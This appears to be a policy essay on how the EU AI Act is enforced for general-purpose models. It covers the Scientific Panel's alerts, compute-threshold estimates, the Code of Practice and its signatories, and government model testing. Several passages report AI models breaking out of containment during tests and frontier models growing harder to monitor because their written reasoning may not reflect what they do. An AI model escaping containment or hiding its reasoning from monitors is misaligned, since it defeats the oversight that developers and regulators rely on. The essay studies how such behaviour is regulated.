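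Two weeks is hardly enough time for the Office to determine that a model is unsafe, though it can decide whether to request more information. It will therefore probably respond to most alerts it takes seriously by first requesting information under Article 91. Even if the Panel is right about the hospital model, the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk.

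Article 92 expressly lists an alert about a concrete risk as one reason for an evaluation. A second regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, explains how evaluations work. The regulation, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allows the Commission to demand the model's source code and weights (the numbers that training produces), as well as tools to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Evaluators may get the same access as the provider's own employees, or more. The Commission can also make the provider switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators do, since a provider could otherwise watch the tests and train the model to pass them.

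The Panel can also take part when the Office acts on an alert. The secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. The Commission normally finds outside evaluators through an open call, but it can appoint members of the Panel directly, so an expert who helped write the alert might end up testing the model. That expert would know what to look for, but the provider would have reason to question their independence and may send the Commission reasoned objections. The Commission must relieve evaluators of a Panel task if the two roles conflict.

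If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, for example to keep a model off the market. But the order must be based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, so an alert that shows only that a model is dangerous is not enough.

If the case moves towards a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to comment on the Commission's preliminary findings. It can also ask to see the file, but its right of access does not cover the Panel's correspondence or internal documents. Panel members can therefore write frankly to one another about the provider, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

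### Estimating a model's training compute

The Panel can sometimes support an alert about systemic risk with a simple calculation of how much computation was used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations, such as additions or multiplications, to train it, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

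Researchers commonly estimate the total with this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, also called its weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

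A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is 80% above the threshold. A model of this size would cross it after about 5.6 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training.

Getting the two inputs is the difficult part. Some developers publish them, especially those that let others download their models, but many of the largest developers keep them secret. When the inputs are secret, the Panel could estimate the number of operations from the hardware instead. Suppose a provider has revealed that it trained the model for 52 days on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, they would have performed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

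Both estimates can be badly wrong. If the true figure could be anywhere from half to double the estimated total, it lies between 0.9 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and the lower end is below the threshold. The model's design matters even more, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in this example used 30 billion of its 300 billion parameters per token, its training would have taken 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold, and an estimate based on its total size would be ten times too high.

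Outsiders can also underestimate a model's computation, because the AI Act includes later stages, such as fine-tuning and producing artificial training data, that developers rarely mention in their announcements. An outside estimate can give the Panel reason to suspect that a model is above the threshold. The Commission can then use Article 91 to get the exact figures from the provider.

### When the alert adds something

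Providers must notify the Commission themselves within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve chips well ahead, so they usually know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. If the provider of our model has already notified the Commission, an alert that repeats the calculation wastes the time of 31 experts.

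The panel's alert is useful when a provider has not notified the Commission about its model. The provider may have left later stages of training out of its compute total, never calculated the total, or deliberately kept quiet. The Commission can respond by designating the model as one with systemic risk. The provider then has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

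It is hard to know how often providers fail to notify, because the system relies on them to report themselves. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, including how much computation they used. The Panel can do a little of this checking with publicly available figures, but it cannot inspect data centres.

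A provider may also notify the Commission and argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold. The Panel could supply evidence against that claim.

I expect alerts to matter most for models below the threshold. A developer can train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one and pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. As training methods improve, the same number of operations also yields more capability each year. The presumption does not cover these models, and a provider can conclude that it has nothing to report. The Commission can still designate them, and the AI Act names a qualified alert as one way to start that process. Because no formula will settle such a case, the Panel would need test results showing that the model performs about as well as the most advanced ones. Its members are well suited to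 this work.

### The year in which nobody could send an alert

The Commission originally gave alerts a larger role. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year in which providers already had duties but it could not yet enforce those duties. The AI Office believed it could start acting on alerts in August 2025. Bertuzzi called this arrangement key to getting companies to sign the voluntary code of practice before fines became possible.

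But for ten of the twelve months that qualified alerts were supposed to cover, nobody had the right to issue one because the Panel had not been appointed. Fear of an alert was therefore not what persuaded companies to sign the code. Applications to join the Panel closed on 14 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the European Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. In late July, the Commission reported that the Panel had recently held its first meeting, only days before full enforcement powers began.

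### The requests of August 2026

After gaining those powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August without waiting for an alert from the Panel.

Virkkunen later told the Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On security, the Office asked whether providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

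Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August, but then he noticed a change of tone. The letters showed that the Office now expected providers to have already checked whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply with its contents.

The Office has sources of warning besides the Panel. It has opened one channel for providers' employees to report violations securely and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission says the Office will treat these reports confidentially. An engineer's report about a dangerous model could therefore reach the Office without the Panel learning of it.

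### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

After their models' break-ins in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarised in October. Voluntary disclosure and formal requests are the lowest steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but such requests do not open formal proceedings.

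The Panel became involved at its special meeting on 9 October, which Virkkunen attended. She said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). After the meeting, the Panel contributed questions to the Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices.

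In November the Commission pressed both companies for more details. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The Panel had discussed this problem on 9 October, so the question may well have come from its members, but the Commission has not said which questions were theirs.

The Panel helped to shape this inquiry but did not start it, since the Office had begun asking about containment before the special meeting. A question about monitoring is better evidence of the Panel's influence than questions about how many incidents there had been and where, which any competent regulator would have asked. It takes some knowledge of current research to see why the monitoring question matters. A developer may try to catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and this safeguard fails if the written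 reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing.

The Panel seems to have contributed informally, since the Commission's account mentions neither a rapporteur's request nor a vote by a third of the members. The informal route is faster than the formal one and may achieve more if the AI Office is willing. But it gives the experts no right to read the answers, because the Regulation provides for access only when the Commission has acted on a formal request from the Panel.

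On 23 November the Panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office described its enforcement work, said where it wanted scientific advice, and invited members to suggest topics of their own. Members then discussed the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. About a quarter of their two-year term had passed, and most of this work was still at the planning stage.

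The Commission's reports on the Panel up to the end of November 2026 mention no qualified alert, and none appears to be public. The Panel may still have sent one, because the Regulation requires the secretariat to publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations but not its alerts. However, an alert about either company seems unlikely, since the Commission described the Panel's role as contributing questions.

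### Whether the law covers a model under test

Constantin reports that lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, because the models were being tested. If the Act does not cover a model until its release, a Panel alert about an unreleased model gives the Commission nothing to enforce.

Article 2 contains two exclusions that could help the companies. The first exempts models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", in the wording of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is a weak defence for a company that trains models to sell them. The second is more useful because it covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A test that goes wrong before release looks like the sort of activity that legislators wanted to exclude.

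But other parts of the Act apply before release. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Legislators would hardly have mentioned development if duties began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise while a model is still in training.

No EU court has decided the question, and the answer may depend on the model. If a company was testing a version it already sold in Europe, it would find it hard to rely on the exclusion for testing before release. The Commission's letters would also be on safer ground if they relied on the argument that, even if a particular test falls outside the Act, a provider's failure to contain one model is relevant to whether it properly manages the risks of its models on the market. This argument supports a request for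 information better than it supports a fine.

### How far the Panel depends on the AI Office

The Panel advises the AI Office but also depends heavily on it. The Office runs the Panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat proposes the Panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them before the Panel can adopt them. The Commission appoints the rapporteurs, and the Office decides whether they get documents and what happens to an alert.

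The payment rules also favour the Office's priorities. Rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks the Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can recover their travel expenses but are not paid for the work. Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere, so a careful alert could take weeks of evenings, and the Office may close it within two weeks without explanation.

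There are good reasons not to let the Panel act alone. A demand for documents exposes a company to fines, and the official who sends it must be able to defend it in court. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that EU institutions cannot give wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. The Court has since relaxed this rule for EU agencies, but a panel of sixty part-time experts would be poorly suited to such powers. The Office is also short of staff and has to choose which cases to pursue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

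None of this justifies letting the Office close an alert without giving reasons. It already has to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, and writing a few paragraphs about a closed alert would take it little effort. Panel members could then see whether their evidence was too weak or the Office had more urgent work.

The Panel's best protection is its freedom to choose its own subjects. The Office can decline to act on an alert, but it cannot stop members from preparing one or a majority from sending it. Members can also start other tasks on their own initiative, including opinions, which the secretariat must publish "without undue delay". If the Office closed an alert about the hospital model, the Panel could use public evidence to write an opinion on how well such models attack hospitals. Journalists and members of the European Parliament would then want to know what the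 Office was doing about it.

The secretariat may withhold an opinion to protect trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last ground is much vaguer than trade secrets, a familiar concept in EU law, and could cover an opinion that embarrassed a European provider or complicated trade talks with the United States. The AI Office is one of the two bodies that run the secretariat, so it would help decide whether to publish an opinion criticising its own inaction.

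## How a voluntary code of practice shapes compliance

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the extra duties of providers of systemic-risk models in a few lines. It does not specify how many tests are enough, how many days a provider has to report an incident, or who in the company should oversee the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in those details for providers that choose to follow it.

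The idea of a code came from national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" for the most versatile models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act soon afterwards, in closed talks. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Code is a stopgap to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards. When the Code came out, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such a standard for general-purpose models.

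### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office began recruiting participants at the end of July 2024. Its public consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September. Companies needed existing or planned business in the EU to take part, and civil society groups needed a presence there. Academics only had to show relevant expertise.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake. The AI Office chose the thirteen experts and gave them legal advice but did not pay them. Most worked at institutions outside the EU.

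*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) counts four rounds of feedback on the code over eleven months. The second draft was almost twice as long as the first, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. All participants could comment in writing on every draft, but few got to speak at the four plenary meetings. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs met the AI Board and members of the European Parliament as well, and anyone else could ask them for a private meeting.

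The code's chairs could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did, whereas European standards bodies work by consensus. The chairs also signed a confidentiality declaration that prevents them from describing the drafting in detail until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Until then, outsiders can compare the drafts but can rarely establish who asked for a change.

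### Which risks a provider must look for

One measure in the Code requires providers to identify the systemic risks their model may pose. The chairs rewrote this measure in every round, and the main dispute was over discrimination.

| Version | Date | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks, with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and automated AI research |
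| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Still on the list, but only if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | On a second list, of risks that providers might consider |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Not among the four named risks, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights in general |

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested against the third draft. They wrote to Virkkunen that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. Reporters Without Borders left the process because the drafts did not deal with threats to reliable information.

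Both sides could find support in the Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination does not belong on the list, because a crude model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as an advanced one, whereas only a very capable model can help somebody build a biological weapon. But the same definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, which legislators would not have included if they had meant to leave such harm out. The AI Office had seen the difficulty early. In a box in the second draft, it noted that the Act already defined systemic risk and suggested that Commission guidelines might be a better place for the subject.

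*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the compromise the chairs settled on. An appendix to the final Code recognises risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then names four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. This shorter list covers fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

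Suppose the hospital-hacking model is also good at screening job applications. Its provider must analyse the risk of cyberattacks in any case, because cyber offence is one of the four specified risks. It must also consider whether the model could discriminate on a large scale, but it may conclude that this is not a systemic risk and analyse it no further.

### Whether industry diluted the text

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access to the drafting of the code. Their main evidence was the workshops for providers. Civil society groups were limited to written comments and large online meetings where participants voted on which questions the chairs should answer.

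The Act treats the two groups differently. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". There is also a practical case for the workshops, since only providers have to carry out the measures and they know best what is technically possible. Neither point shows that the chairs heard enough from people whom a model might harm, and legislators could have worded Article 56 differently.

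The chairs replied to their critics mostly through the drafts. In the introduction to the third draft, they wrote that they had made substantial changes in response to feedback but kept the Code's objectives. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs of the three systemic-risk groups describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

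The final Code kept some requirements that providers had opposed. One industry submission in spring 2025 asked the drafters to remove a duty to report how much computation a model uses to answer questions, but the final documentation form still includes it. Large developers had also resisted compulsory testing by outsiders, but the Code requires it before a systemic-risk model is released. A provider is exempt only if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

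The second exception could become a loophole, since a provider might set requirements for evaluators so strict that nobody meets them. The AI Office has since held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A common standard would make it harder for providers to claim that no suitable evaluator exists.

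The providers' strongest influence probably came from their ability to refuse to sign, rather than from the workshops. Everybody involved knew that a voluntary code would be useless if no large developer signed it, so the chairs had to write something that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would accept. All three signed within three weeks of publication, which suggests that the chairs had already dealt with their main objections. Leading members of the European Parliament complained of "intense lobbying" but called the result "a compromise that retains core protections". That seems fair for the safety chapter as a whole. The text on discrimination did become weaker, but the published drafts cannot show whether lobbying or the legal argument was responsible.

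### The three chapters

The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. For transparency, signatories fill in a standard form describing each model, including how they trained it and how much energy the training used. For copyright, they adopt a policy on the material they collect, take steps to stop their models reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints.

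The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of systemic-risk models. Each provider writes a framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk. For each model, it identifies the risks, analyses them with tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It records all this in a model report for the AI Office.

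*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to share the results with a named authority. In most of these jurisdictions, the analysis stays inside the company. By contrast, signatories to the Code report regularly to the AI Office, which doesn't have to formally demand each report.

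The reports may be hard to use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, criticises how much discretion providers have over biological risks. Providers use different methods and points of comparison, so the AI Office can hardly tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. Most tests also examine the version of the model that ordinary customers get. Some companies give selected researchers a version with fewer safeguards, which may be riskier, but they evaluate it less consistently.

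More detailed rules would make the reports easier to compare but would become outdated sooner. Methods for testing models change within months, while the Code only has to be reviewed about every two years.

### Who in the company is responsible

The last of the four working groups dealt with management, and much of its work went into Commitment 8. Under it, signatories decide who is responsible for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give those people what they need to do the job (8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (8.3).

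Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. Under the Code, a company fulfils the measure if it assigns them roughly as follows, with simpler arrangements for small firms.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
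| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole arrangement works | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

In the hospital example, the head of research would be responsible for the risk that the model attacks a hospital, because their teams built the model. A chief risk officer would check whether the tests were good enough. Internal auditors would examine both and report to the board's risk committee. If the chief risk officer also ran the research department, nobody on the executive team could object to a release without delaying their own project.

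This structure closely resembles the "three lines of defense", a model used in finance and other industries. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed it for AI companies. The people who create a risk manage it, a second group supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Schuett argued that the model could reveal risks nobody is responsible for and help the board supervise management.

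Banks have used the same model with mixed results. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk officers lacked the status to challenge the staff who made the money. An AI company could repeat this mistake if it appointed a chief risk officer but ignored their advice.

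Measures 8.2 and 8.3 are partly a safeguard against that. Resources under Measure 8.2 include staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety teams compete with product teams for chips and cannot test a large model without them. Signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. A company must also not retaliate against employees who take those concerns to the authorities.

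The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains how to interpret the Code's allocation of responsibility for risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for the first. It interprets the Code much as a court would interpret a law, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose. It also draws on practice in other industries where failures can kill people.

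Suppose a company with 400 employees also makes its head of research responsible for monitoring systemic risk, and argues that the measure lets it divide responsibilities to suit its structure. The sentence it relies on supports this argument if read alone. The surrounding text counts against it, because the Code describes an arrangement that keeps monitoring separate from research. The purpose of the measure counts against it even more clearly, since monitoring is of little use as a second check if the head of research does it.

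The report also takes account of two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. Proportionality might favour a lighter arrangement for a company with only one modest model. *Effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has practical effect, favours a real separation of roles.

The checklist gives companies concrete steps to work through, but completing it offers no formal protection. The report is not an official Commission guideline, so providers cannot hold the Commission to it as they could to a guideline. A provider could still cite it as a sensible reading of the Code, and the AI Office would find it awkward to dismiss a report that its own department had published.

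### What the Code can prove

Article 55 allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. The Code needed endorsement first, and the Commission and the AI Board each assessed it as adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply.

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of that endorsement. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* says that signatories who keep to the Code have a presumption of conformity, so the Commission would have to assume they complied unless it could show otherwise. But the Act grants that presumption only to companies that follow official European standards, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out. The Code itself supports the narrower view, since it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A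 signatory can therefore follow the whole Code and still be found to have broken the law, though the Commission would need a good explanation.

The Commission has announced that it will trust signatories of the Code more and mainly check whether they keep their commitments. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. The Commission expects these providers to report their measures to the AI Office, ideally with a comparison to the Code, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

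The Commission can also treat commitments made under the code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, which can reduce the amount but does not change the maximum. Neither the Act nor the Commission has set a percentage for this reduction. No provider of general-purpose models has yet been fined, so companies can only guess how large the reduction will be.

Until July 2026 the Commission had the stronger power to approve a code by a binding decision and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act did not define this term. On one reading, approval would have made the Code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, so even companies that had refused to sign would have had to follow it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this power before the Commission had used it on the Code. The reason given in the proposal was that codes "have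 limited legal effect".

The deletion protects providers that refuse to sign. It also ends a legal argument about whether the adequacy assessment was enough to count as approval. The Act had referred to an "approved" code, and some readers thought approval required a binding decision. The assessment is now the only official endorsement a code can get.

The Commission still has one way to impose rules on all providers. If it finds a code inadequate, it can adopt binding "common rules" for how they carry out their duties. It cannot easily do this while it maintains that the present Code is adequate. But the Commission and the AI Board must keep checking whether codes achieve their objectives, and a revised Code would need a new assessment. Providers that tried to weaken the Code too much in the next round would risk being subject to the Commission's rules instead.

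### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies signed the whole Code at the start. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the list now contains 21:

- From North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- From Europe and elsewhere: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

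Only small companies have left the list of signatories. The large developers that signed in 2025 remain, including Google, which warned when it signed that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright part "clearly over-reach". The company must therefore show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. The Act provides for almost the opposite case, in which the provider of a less risky model signs the first two chapters and leaves out safety. The Commission accepted xAI's choice anyway, so in practice there are three codes that a provider can sign separately. It is hard to see who would challenge this in court, because it suits both the companies and the Commission.

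Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that it would hold back both the development of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them.

Kaplan's objection about scope has some merit, because Article 55 does not mention the board committee or anonymous staff survey included in the Code. However, a voluntary text may go further than the law, since a company that finds it excessive can decline to sign. Meta's stronger objection is that the Code is less voluntary than it looks. According to GovAI, the Code informs how the Commission assesses the alternative methods of providers that did not sign, so Meta may have to explain why it omits a measure even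 though it did not sign the Code.

Meta's argument about legal uncertainty is weaker. It remained subject to the same vague duties after refusing to sign, and it gave up the most detailed account of how to meet them. But it kept the freedom to design a cheaper system and avoided making promises that journalists could hold against it.

Signatories have begun to use the Code to present themselves to the regulator. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code. The Commission could start imposing fines two days later. A company's description of its own compliance is weak evidence that it complies, but it helps the AI Office ask about specific promises.

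### The same incident at two companies

Suppose criminals use two providers' models to attack hospitals, and each attack permanently destroys the systems that run a large hospital. Only one provider has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The Act requires both to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for the worst damage to critical infrastructure to fifteen days for less urgent cases. Both providers report their model's role six days after learning of it.

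| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Report without undue delay | The same |
| Deadline | Two days, under the Code | None in days; the provider must justify its own procedure |
| Position after six days | It has missed its own deadline | It can argue that six days was not undue delay |
| What the Commission must show for a fine | That the delay broke the Act, and was intentional or negligent | The same |
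| Effect on the fine | Its commitments may count in its favour, though less so if it ignored them | No commitments under the Code to count |

On this one point the signatory may be worse off, because it accepted a clear deadline and missed it, so it can hardly argue that it did not know what was expected. The non-signatory has more room to argue but may not succeed, because the Commission can point out that 21 companies and xAI accepted two days as reasonable for such an incident.

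A signatory has the advantage that the AI Office already has its framework and a report on the model, so an investigation can begin with the incident itself. A non-signatory may first have to explain how it manages risk. Mätzler found that, in the letters of August 2026, providers that had not signed were asked to show another way of complying. For a company with many models, those explanations could cost more than meeting the Code's deadlines.

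### What the Signatory Taskforce does

Even a detailed code leaves questions about how to apply it, so the signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

The Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office explained how providers can learn about risks by studying how people use a model after its release. Tests before release show what the model can do under controlled conditions. Records of actual use could reveal, for instance, that customers keep combining the model with hacking tools that the provider never tested.

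The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which some developers reserve the right to relax their own safety rules if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. These developers reason that holding back would then reduce the total risk very little. But every company can make the same argument about the others and use each release to justify the next. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

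The Office reviewed a copyright measure on web crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites for training. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to give crawlers instructions, such as to stay out. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers, including whether they follow these instructions, so that authors can find out which company is collecting their work and how to stop it.

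Signatories could also use a common approach to forecasts. Companies divide risks into tiers, where a higher tier might mean that a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own instead of only assisting an expert. The Code requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has built so far. The signatory can give a range of dates or probabilities, must explain its assumptions, and may draw on forecasts it has made with other providers. If several companies expected to reach the same tier within six months, the AI Office would know which safeguards to ask about first. However, a company might prefer to give a late date, because an early one invites questions about why its safeguards are not ready.

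The AI Act does not mention the Taskforce, which has no power to change the Code, declare a company compliant or excuse it from a duty. Its discussions matter because the AI Office leads them and also prepares enforcement. A signatory that heard the Office's view on marginal-risk clauses in July would find it hard to claim in December that it had misunderstood the clauses. Meta and other companies that have not signed do not get this early notice of the Office's views, and neither do the civil society groups that commented on the drafts.

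## What government institutes achieve by testing models with developers' consent

Signatories of the EU's Code do most of their own testing and send the results to the AI Office. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run tests themselves, often before the developer releases the model. They need the developer's permission, since neither can demand access as the Commission can under Article 92 of the AI Act. Developers have nevertheless shown them systems that few outsiders see, and have fixed some of the weaknesses the institutes found.

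### What each side gives

Suppose the provider of the hospital-hacking model invites a testing institute to examine it six weeks before release. The testers want to know whether the model can break into a hospital network, and whether its safeguards would stop a criminal who asked it to. The version that customers will get may refuse. A refusal suggests that the safeguards work, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

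The institute therefore asks for a second version of the model that refuses fewer requests. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.

In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave both institutes prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal documents about how they worked, and the scores its filters assigned to the testers' messages. With this access, which a criminal would not have, testers can find in days a weakness that an outsider might need months to discover, and the developer can fix it first.

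In return, the developer gets a report on its model's weaknesses from specialists it did not have to hire. It may also get help that no company could buy. Anthropic, for example, cannot easily check whether its model Claude reveals secrets about nuclear weapons, because its staff are not supposed to know them. In 2025 it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which does know them, to build a filter that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter was right 96% of the time in early tests. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings for the same reason, and officials from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

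The developer still decides which model and version to hand over, and for how long. It also decides whether to fix the problems the institute finds and whether to release the model anyway. Companies accept the arrangement partly because it is useful and partly, no doubt, because a government that can test by agreement has less reason to legislate.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards national security and American competitiveness. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

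On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for joint research and for tests before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The government had renegotiated those older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and its AI Action Plan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's responsibilities, including its agreements with developers, are not written into law. All five companies can therefore presumably withdraw from their agreements.

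By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. NIST did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many covered cyberattacks, covered biology or led a developer to change anything. In published evaluations from late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for their skill in biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards.

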